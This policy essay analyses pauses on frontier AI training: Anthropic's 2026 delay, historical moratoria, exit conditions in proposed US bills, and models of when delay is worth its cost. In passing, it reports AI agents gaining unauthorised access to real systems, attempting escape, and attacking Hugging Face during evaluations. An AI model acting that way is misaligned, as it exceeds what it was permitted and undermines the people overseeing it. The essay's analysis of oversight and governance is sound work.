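On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, because an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. At the end of August, it was preparing to resume testing with new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It had also built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, Fortune reported.

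Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January for different reasons. Amodei gave two main ones, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. Amodei promised to wait longer if this work had not gone well enough by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, and that Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of the lost time.

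Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before the essay appeared, in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. In the passage NDTV reported, Anthropic does not mention alignment, the other reason given in the essay.

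The software blog Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account of the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts, and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The writer did accept that the schedule had changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. There is fair evidence that Anthropic delayed a training run, but only its own word for how long, and the evidence doesn't show what the company would consider a reason to wait beyond January. The same objection applies to the 14-day waiting period between training a model and using it to develop the next, which Anthropic announced in the same essay.

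Anthropic could answer much of this without a new law. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's. They could confirm the dates, and if Anthropic published its January goals beforehand, others could judge whether it had kept its promise. It has published some figures on the work so far. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of fixes is evidence of effort, but outsiders can't work out from it how many flaws remain.

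The commercial cost is also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Investors may have expected it to be short. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic had already withdrawn a stronger promise. Axios noted that until February 2026 its safety policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them.

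### Why some pauses led to rules

| Pause | Length | Who could enforce it | Work during the pause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | Nobody | Agree on containment | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | 7 months | City council | Assess the risk to residents | City law, 1977 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 34 months | Nobody | Negotiate a treaty | Partial ban in 1963, after tests had resumed |
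| Virus research, 2014–17 | 38 months | Government, as funder | Weigh risks and benefits | Funding review, in dispute since |
| Genome editing, proposed 2019 | 5 years suggested | Nobody | National debates | No global moratorium |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Isolate and monitor research systems | Internal controls |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI | Find and close escape routes | Internal controls |
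| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic | Protect weights, improve alignment | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest |

The two seven-month pauses led to rules that have lasted for half a century, while the longest pause led to rules that were disputed within a few years, so length alone explains very little. A pause's length does still have to fit its task, as the influenza researchers found when their 60-day pause stretched to a year.

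Giving a pause a named task helps, but the nuclear negotiators had one too, and nobody could adopt an answer over the objections of one side. The NIH, however, could write its guidelines into every grant, and the Cambridge council could pass an ordinance. The power to enforce the pause itself mattered less. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium voluntarily, and the NIH gained power over them only with the guidelines.

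A voluntary pause is easier to keep in a small community, because everyone knows who is doing the work and people value their reputations. But those pressures don't stop someone who doesn't care what the others think. He Jiankui went ahead with clinical use of heritable genome editing even though the field was small and had a broad consensus against it.

These conclusions rest on very few cases, too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the authority behind it. The five older cases are famous, and there must be other calls for a pause that people ignored and forgot. The three cases that ended in rules all come from biology. Two of them belong to the same controversy, and Cambridge borrowed most of its rules from the NIH, so they hardly count as independent successes.

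The comparison with AI is weakest where money is concerned. Most of the biologists of 1974 worked at universities on public grants and had nothing to sell yet, so a funding agency could set rules for their research. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research and compete for customers, and no public agency can stop a training run by withholding a grant. The recombinant DNA scientists were also lucky that they could test weakened bacteria cheaply and that the dangers turned out to be smaller than they had feared, which meant that a mistake in the first guidelines mostly just delayed their research. An AI company that writes rules for one model has to apply them to a more capable one a few months later, and the incidents of 2026 have made the danger from AI look larger.

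Cambridge also had the laboratories within its borders. Its council could send someone to inspect them, and Harvard could not easily move. No single city, state or country contains all the frontier AI developers, so it is much harder to find an authority that could adopt an answer for all of them than a board that could work one out.

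## Should a pause end on a date, on a condition, or not at all?

A pause on training frontier models should usually end on a condition, provided that the law names someone to certify that the condition has been met and makes legislators vote again if it is still unmet after a set time. A fixed date is likely to arrive before the work is done, while a condition without a further vote can extend a pause years beyond what its supporters wanted. The most far-reaching AI bill before Congress in 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has an exit condition that is fairly easy to observe but easy to manipulate.

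### Five ending rules

Legislatures often fail to act, so it matters a great deal what happens to a pause when they do nothing. That default also puts the burden of proof on people who dislike it, who have to persuade everyone else to change it.

| Ending rule | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Training resumes | Supporters of a longer pause | Prepare quietly and wait |
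| Date with renewal | Training resumes | Supporters, at every renewal | Attach the renewal to a bill that must pass, or stall until the date goes by |
| Scheduled review | The pause continues | Whoever wants a change after the review | Pick friendly reviewers, or postpone the review |
| Exit condition | The pause continues | Those who want to resume | Weaken the test, or refuse to certify a pass |
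| Prohibition without end | The ban continues | Those who want repeal | Argue that a system falls outside the definition |

A restriction that is set to expire can still continue by default in practice. The clause in the US budget that blocks pregnancies with edited embryos lapses every year unless Congress renews it. But few legislators would vote down a budget over one clause, so ending the ban now takes more effort than keeping it.

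A sunset clause can also limit a rule that favours the companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House draft that would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models. Unless Congress renewed it, the provision would expire after three years and the states would regain their powers.

A scheduled review is weaker than a renewal requirement because no one has to act on its findings. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review its list of prohibited uses every year, but the list changes only if legislators amend it. A later legislature can also repeal an indefinite prohibition, but the law does not schedule any occasion for reconsidering it.

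### A problem with an even chance of a solution in 18 months

Suppose a pause is meant to last until researchers solve one safety problem. They have an even chance of solving it within 18 months, and the rate of success is constant, so a month of work is as likely to succeed late in the pause as early on. The chance that they have solved it by month *t* is then

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/18).

| Month | Chance that the problem is solved |
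|---|---|
| 6 | 21% |
| 12 | 37% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 24 | 60% |
| 36 | 75% |
| 60 | 90% |

A six-month pause would expire with the problem unsolved about four times out of five. Assuming a constant rate of success, researchers would be no closer to a solution after six months of failure, so a six-month renewal would also have a 21% chance of success. Someone who thought the first six months worthwhile would have the same reason to support the renewal.

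A pause with an exit condition would last 26 months on average, but one time in ten it would last more than five years. Several conditions would make it longer. With two independent problems of this kind, the chance of having solved both reaches 50% only after about 32 months. Someone must also check the solution, which adds time.

The constant rate is the least realistic part of the example, because nobody knows in advance how hard a research problem is or whether it can be solved. Suppose there is initially a one in five chance that the problem is unsolvable. After five years without success, that chance rises to about 72%, because a solvable problem would probably have been solved by then. The pause would in practice have become a permanent ban, and legislators should have to decide whether they want one. This is the best reason to combine an exit condition with a compulsory vote.

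### The forum debate of September 2023

In September 2023, as the six months of the Future of Life Institute's letter ran out, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and many of its members worry about extinction. Almost everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, sorted their positions into five groups, which differ largely in how the pause would end:

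- A simple pause lasts six months or some other fixed period.
- A surgical pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and ends just before less careful rivals catch up.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have an agency that can examine new frontier models.
- A total stop has no planned end, though better chips and methods would eventually make it very hard to enforce.
- The last group wanted no pause at all.

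The organisers found nobody to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. Alexander thought they had signed it as a compromise, to express support for something else. Oddly, the end of a surgical pause depends on rivals' progress, not on whether the work is finished. If the leading developers were two years ahead, they would pause for slightly less than two years, but they might not know how large their lead was.

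An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory made the main case for a conditional pause. Developers would continue until a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests. For example, the trigger might be a model that could do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running without human help, with 80% reliability. Developers would then stop until they had shown that the risk would not arise. The alternative was an unconditional pause, such as an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

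The researcher thought a conditional pause would give safety researchers better models to study, and expected it to be more popular because no one would have to stop what they were already doing. It might also last longer, because people would be more willing to accept a long pause after seeing evidence of danger. The researcher admitted that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder to game, and that a conditional one might start too late, though setting the trigger low would reduce that risk.

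Later events support part of this case. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, quotes promises of this kind from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and complains that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to honour them. That complaint is too harsh on OpenAI, which had stopped some of its training that summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Evidence of danger did make a pause easier to accept. But Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February, a few months before the incidents that might have tested it. A developer that sets its own conditions can change them just when they are about to matter, so a conditional pause needs an outside authority to enforce the original terms.

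David Manheim argued for a system of AI governance with no set end date. A monitoring agency would quickly approve small models and routine uses, and examine new frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves. Training would stop only until the agency was ready, and the rules would then stay in force. Manheim saw little point in a pause that just expired. Others, including Rob Bensinger, who wanted a much longer halt, were less worried about a pause expiring. The reply to Manheim was that even a two-year moratorium gives more time and sets a precedent.

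The precedent set by a two-year moratorium is probably worth more than the extra time. Governments that had enforced one would have inspectors, a working definition and some idea of which countries comply, which would make a second moratorium easier. In the worked example, the two years themselves leave the problem unsolved in 40% of cases.

Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause might never end. He cited temporary moratoria that had become permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and regulators so strict that the construction of nuclear power stations almost stopped for decades. The test ban is a weak example, because the moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed after 34 months and the 1963 treaty had no end date from the start. The power stations are a better example, because the US Congress never voted to stop building them, although some states did. Alexander makes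 a similar point about housing in California, where he thinks regulation has come close to a ban that voters a century ago would have thought impossible.

Nora Belrose, who opposed any pause, expected the question of when to lift one to become a "highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research. The objection applies to any pause without a fixed end date, and even a fixed date can lead to a fight over renewal. A condition that officials can check with little judgment would leave less to dispute.

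Manheim concluded from the debate that participants differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and many who expected it to go badly seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. If he was right, the two sides should be able to agree in advance on what evidence would end a pause.

### What would count as consensus and public support?

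The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The statement, as quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is a broad consensus among scientists that development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in".

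The words "not lifted before" mean that the prohibition must stay until both conditions are met, but a government could keep it in place even after that. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so companies could continue to train today's models, and somebody would have to decide at what point a training run became an attempt at superintelligence.

The scientists would have to agree that development "will be done" safely, not just that it can be. A researcher might accept that a safe method exists but doubt that a company racing its competitors would follow it. The consensus would therefore have to cover the technology, the developers' conduct and the government's supervision, and AI researchers have no special expertise in the last two.

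Nobody has said how to measure this consensus. One method is a survey, but the result would depend heavily on whom the organisers asked, and many of the leading experts work for the companies that want to go ahead. A head count also gives little information about the stakes. If 90% of researchers thought a project safe and the other 10% expected a catastrophe, many people would call that a broad consensus and still want to hear the minority's reasons. Another method is an expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research and states how confident its authors are. But climate scientists have more than a century of measurements, while a panel on superintelligence would have to judge a system not yet built, using theory and weaker models.

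Public buy-in could mean a majority in an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. These can give different answers, so a government could choose the method and timing most likely to produce the one it wanted. The Statement also doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to agree. A referendum in the United States would leave out nearly everyone who shares the risk. The scientists who proposed a moratorium on heritable genome editing in 2019 addressed this by letting each country judge whether its own society broadly agreed. That approach is harder to defend for superintelligence, because one country's mistake could affect every other country.

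Vague conditions are acceptable in a public appeal of a few dozen words meant to collect signatures, but in a statute they would leave the decision to whoever was in office. Legislators who wanted to use these conditions would at least have to name the panel, the question it must answer about a specific development plan, and the share of votes that counts as public support. They would also have to say what happens if the scientists agree and the public does not.

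### The data center moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. Its House counterpart, H.R. 9442, followed on 24 June and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to allow time for strong federal safeguards. Sanders quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in the bill's findings but does not use its conditions.

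The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, so the bill would limit future computing power and only indirectly pause AI development.

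Construction could resume once Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, including through policies that prevent job losses
- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs
- the communities affected can approve or reject them.

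One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium, which would otherwise continue even if every aim had been met. That requirement would make it clear to everyone whether the moratorium was over. But Congress can repeal its own statutes, so a later majority could lift the moratorium without achieving any of the aims. The list works as a political bargain, in which an industry that wants to build has a reason to support the other laws.

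The list is far too long to serve as the exit condition for a safety measure. The bill has at least eight conditions, and the worked example showed how much a second one adds to the wait. No law could guarantee some of them. For example, Congress can pay for retraining, but it cannot ensure that AI displaces no workers. The Secretary of Energy would have to report every quarter on the data centers' water use, noise, emissions and wages, among other things. Those figures would help Congress judge the aims that concern data centers, but not whether AI products were safe.

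### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced a second, much stricter bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would temporarily pause advanced AI, permanently ban superintelligence, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to administer both measures.

The Standard reports that the House bill generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it if trained on about 17 trillion tokens of text. An earlier Senate bill on testing advanced AI, S. 2938, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

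During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Taken literally, this rule would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. A sensible version would exempt such repairs, but developers could then try to pass off improvements as repairs.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Developers would then have to submit a plan before starting work on an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This closely resembles Manheim's regulatory pause of 2023.

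The ban on superintelligence would stay in place, but its wording changed in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The bill as introduced requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change matters because a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. Both definitions also include any system that can disempower humanity.

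The bill also permanently bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Current models can already deceive people, and developers use them to write much of the code for their successors. Depending on how the department measured these abilities, the ban could leave hardly any frontier model legal even after the department ended the pause, and might then restrict AI more than the pause did.

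People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action to dissolve the company and cancel its charter. Penalties this severe might deter even very rich companies. They also make vague definitions more dangerous, since an engineer could go to prison over a disagreement about whether a model deceives people.

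As of December 2026, neither version had become law. The Senate had referred its bill to the Commerce Committee, and the House had referred its own to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills lapse when Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the margins reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has rejected mandatory licensing of new models.

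Congress also has a milder option, the Frontier Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under this kind of conditional pause, development would instead continue unless the government could show danger in time.

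### Is a staffed department a good exit condition?

The condition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much easier to certify than scientific consensus, because anyone can check whether a department has employees and has published rules. It would also make companies want Congress to fund the department quickly, and they would hesitate to challenge its rules in court if winning could bring the pause back. Under a fixed date, by contrast, companies gain when the regulator is slow, because the pause runs out before the rules arrive.

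The condition depends only on whether the regulator is ready, so AI could be as dangerous when the pause ends as when it began. This is acceptable if the department then examines each system properly, because safety is tested at approval, but if the rules are weak, the pause will have achieved little.

"Fully staffed" is a poor test even of readiness. Large agencies always have vacancies, so a strict reading might extend the pause indefinitely, while a loose one would let the department declare itself fully staffed whenever it liked. The president would have to nominate its head, the Senate confirm the nominee, and Congress fund the staff. Any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts with people who would write lenient rules.

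The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how this can happen. Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened a year later without a director, because Republican senators refused to confirm anyone until Congress changed the bureau's structure. Until it had a director, it could not use some of its powers over lenders that were not banks. President Obama appointed a director during a recess in January 2012, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013, three years after the law passed. On a strict reading, a pause set to end when the bureau was "fully staffed" would have lasted at least those three years, for reasons unrelated to the safety of financial products.

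A better condition would list the key posts to be filled, such as the head of the department and a minimum number of technical examiners, and would require final rules. The department would also have to show that it could do the work by examining a frontier model already on the market. An outside office could certify the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a natural choice.

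Congress should also have to vote if the condition is still unmet after, say, two years. The pause would continue unless a majority voted to end it, because restarting a training run is easier than recalling a dangerous model that has escaped. Without a fixed timetable, party leaders could avoid the vote. Congress has bound itself to such timetables before, for trade agreements and military base closures.

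## What would a longer delay cost, and when is it worth the cost?

A longer delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by enough to make up for the benefits people go without in the meantime. Under assumptions that favour haste, each extra year has to cut the risk of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points. A delay of a few years can achieve this if the risk is substantial and safety research is making progress. Decades are much harder to justify, because most of the harms of a pause grow with its length while the gains from further research usually shrink.

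### The break-even point for one year

In general, a delay is worthwhile when

fall in the probability of disaster × what the disaster would destroy > benefits forgone.

If a safe superintelligence would end all deaths on the day of its release, an unsafe one would kill everyone, and only people now alive count, then a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.75 percentage points. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive, which fits the United Nations' estimate of between seven and eight deaths per 1,000 people. Those 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and a fall of 0.75 percentage points in the chance of everyone's death would save the same number on average.

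More exactly, if a share *d* of people die during the delay and a risk *p* remains at the end of it, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than *d* × (1 − *p*). If 0.75% of people die during the delay and the remaining risk is 50%, the risk must fall by more than 0.375 percentage points. The required fall is smaller than 0.75 points because about half of the people who die during the delay would have died in the disaster anyway.

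The threshold is much lower if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a delay only makes them wait for better technology. If there were nine future people for every living one, and all counted equally, the threshold would be 0.075 percentage points. It never reaches zero, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) assumes a background risk of about 0.1% a year. At that rate, each year of delay has to reduce the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points, however many future people there are.

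So even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should not wait for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the two kinds of risk for humanity as a whole and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

If AI's benefits come slowly, the threshold changes less than one might expect. Suppose a safe superintelligence needed 20 years to end all deaths. A year's delay would move that date to year 21, so it would still mean one more year of deaths. The threshold falls if people care less about distant benefits. Discounting them by 3% a year, for example, would lower it to about 0.4 points. It also falls if ordinary medicine would have saved some of these people, or if AI never ends all deaths. If AI prevented only one death in five, the threshold would be 0.15 points.

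Each further year of delay may also reduce the risk by less. If an initial risk of 20% falls each year by 10% of what remains, the first year of delay reduces it by 2 percentage points and the tenth by 0.77. The tenth year is still worth waiting for, but the eleventh falls just short of breaking even. If the risk halved every year instead, only the first four years would be worth it, because little risk would then remain. With an initial risk of 5% that falls by 10% a year, even the first year would not be worth it, because it would reduce the risk by only half a point.

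The safety problem from the earlier example, with an even chance of a solution within 18 months, passes the test easily. If it carried a 10% risk of disaster until someone solved it, the 37% chance of a solution within a year would lower the expected risk by 3.7 percentage points. But nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and researchers disagree widely about how high that risk is, so the arithmetic is most useful for showing people which assumptions they would have to defend.

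### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die first.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. Launching at a risk *x* of immediate extinction therefore raises life expectancy if

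(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97%. This striking figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Few people want to ban superintelligence forever, so his second model, about how long to wait, is more useful. Let *p₀* be the risk of extinction at launch today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate before launch and *m₁* the rate after a successful one. The best delay is then

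*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting has no net benefit. Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m₀*, at 2.5%, which is one divided by a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. This is more than three times the share of people who die each year, and the choice greatly affects the results. The third column below comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column applies the same formula to a death rate of 0.75%.

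| Initial risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at 2.5% | Best delay at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

Carlsmith suspected that Bostrom's rate was too high, though he had not fully worked out why. It is too high because deaths are not spread evenly over those 40 years. Most people alive today are fairly young, so few of them will die next year, and their death rate will climb as they age. A constant 2.5% therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because today's population would be dying faster by then. But with an initial risk of 20% and slow progress, the right delay is much closer to ten years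 than to eight months.

Discounting future years of life by 3% lengthens the eight-month delay in the table to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of only 1% a year, the same discount changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, so no single date is best for every age group.

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready in five years. The risk falls by 5% a year until then, at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months afterward, and more slowly after that. The best pause starts when the system is ready and lasts about nine months if the initial risk was 20%, or 16 months if it was 50%. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI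 445*, took it to mean that slowing down might make sense "at the very end", though it would be risky.

Pausing between training and release is good advice only if developers can keep a finished system safely contained. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, although no one had released them for that purpose, and a pause before release does nothing about such harm. Bostrom's corrected death rate would also allow a longer pause.

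His results on testing are more robust because they depend less on any one number. In his model, developers can test the system repeatedly and decide each time whether to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raised the risk. By his measure of people's interests, testing did better than a fixed delay in all eight scenarios, which is a reason to end a pause when a condition is met rather than on a fixed date.

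In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called Bostrom's position accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, and described it as "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is partly fair, since Bostrom would speed up the early stages in many of his scenarios. But his tables also include delays of several years, and he wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A more serious problem is that he left future generations for later work. In 2003 he calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years if all potential future people count. A government that cares about its citizens' descendants, but not equally about everyone who might ever live, would reach an answer somewhere between these two results.

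### Overhang

Chips and methods can accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends, which is known as an overhang. Suppose developers stop training more powerful models for two years. Meanwhile, the computing power available to them grows 2.5 times a year, and better methods let them get three times as much out of the same computing power each year. When the pause ends, they could train a model with the equivalent of

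(2.5 × 3)² ≈ 56

times the computing power of the last one.

A pause that also limits chips or research leaves a smaller overhang. In the table, methods take two years to improve threefold when research runs at half speed.

| What continues during the pause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips, and research | 7.5 times | 56 times | 23,700 times |
| Growth in chips, and research at half speed | 4.3 times | 19 times | 1,500 times |
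| Research only | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| Research at half speed only | 1.7 times | 3 times | 16 times |

Senator Sanders's data center moratorium, combined with a pause on training, would reduce the overhang that the pause creates. Restricting research would reduce it further, but officials would have to decide which ideas people may work on, and safety researchers need many of the ideas they would restrict.

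The inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over two years, methods would become about 8 times more efficient, with a range of about 3 to 28 times. If computing power still grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the overhang would be between about 20 and 170 times.

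Growth in computing power would probably also change during a pause. In the 2023 forum debate, Nora Belrose expected chip performance for a given price to double every two and a half years, which is only a 1.7-fold increase in two years. Total computing power has grown faster because companies also buy more chips, and they might buy fewer if they could not use them for training. Research might also slow, since many experiments need a lot of computing power, though AI systems that do research could speed it up.

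A 56-fold jump would leave models no more powerful than they would have been without the pause, but developers might skip the intermediate models and lose the chance to discover new problems while those problems were still manageable. A government could prevent this by lifting the pause in stages. If each new training run could use at most three times the effective computing power of the largest run so far, developers would need four steps to use up the overhang, with time for tests after each. Belrose doubted that governments would manage such a careful exit, and political pressure to catch up would be strong. The limit would also have to count improvements in methods, which are harder to measure than chips.

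### Would a pause set back alignment research?

Belrose thought that a pause would harm alignment research, which it was meant to help. Researchers improve alignment by watching a model misbehave, changing something and testing it again. During a pause in 2023, they could have tested their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose language models worth studying and, in her view, produced theories that were mostly useless or misleading.

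She also thought alignment research was almost impossible to separate from capabilities research. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers made it both better behaved and more useful. If the two advance together, a pause that stops capabilities research will also slow alignment research.

Her objection to a pause, which resembles Amodei's, was reasonable in 2023. The best reply is that researchers can still study existing models during a pause on more powerful ones, and there is now a great deal to study. Nobody knows, for example, how to rule out another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Researchers could work on this for a long time before they needed a more capable model, but they would eventually need one because some failures may appear only in more capable models. This limits how long a complete halt remains useful, but it is compatible with a pause that ends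 in tests and a controlled step to a more capable model.

Belrose was optimistic partly because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. This gives alignment researchers an advantage over parents and teachers, but interpretability researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model. Matthew Barnett, who was less confident in the same debate, doubted that companies could prove a new system safe, even in decades, without a breakthrough in interpretability.

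### How a temporary pause could become permanent

Barnett opposed an indefinite pause partly because of this lack of proof. If the law required proof of safety and nobody could provide it, legislators would extend the pause by default. In 2023 he estimated a chance of between 10% and 50% that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. Legislatures could ban the technology openly, extend a pause that was meant to be short, or regulate so strictly that companies give up.

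Overhang makes this worse because a longer pause leads to a larger and more dangerous jump in capabilities when it ends, which gives politicians more reason to extend it. Bostrom describes a similar trap in which the people in charge always prefer to launch later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

Barnett expected a pause to do more harm and less good the longer it lasted. People would go without new medicines and greater wealth. As chips and methods improved, more groups would be able to afford to train dangerous models, and he thought stopping all of them for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. He was much less sure about a brief pause and took no firm position on it.

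One participant replied at the time that countries would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state. A pause can therefore fail without ending in tyranny. Barnett might answer that emergency powers have outlived emergencies before, and that governments now have much better tools for surveillance. Even so, the police state would result from refusing to let the pause end, and legislators can decide in advance to let it end.

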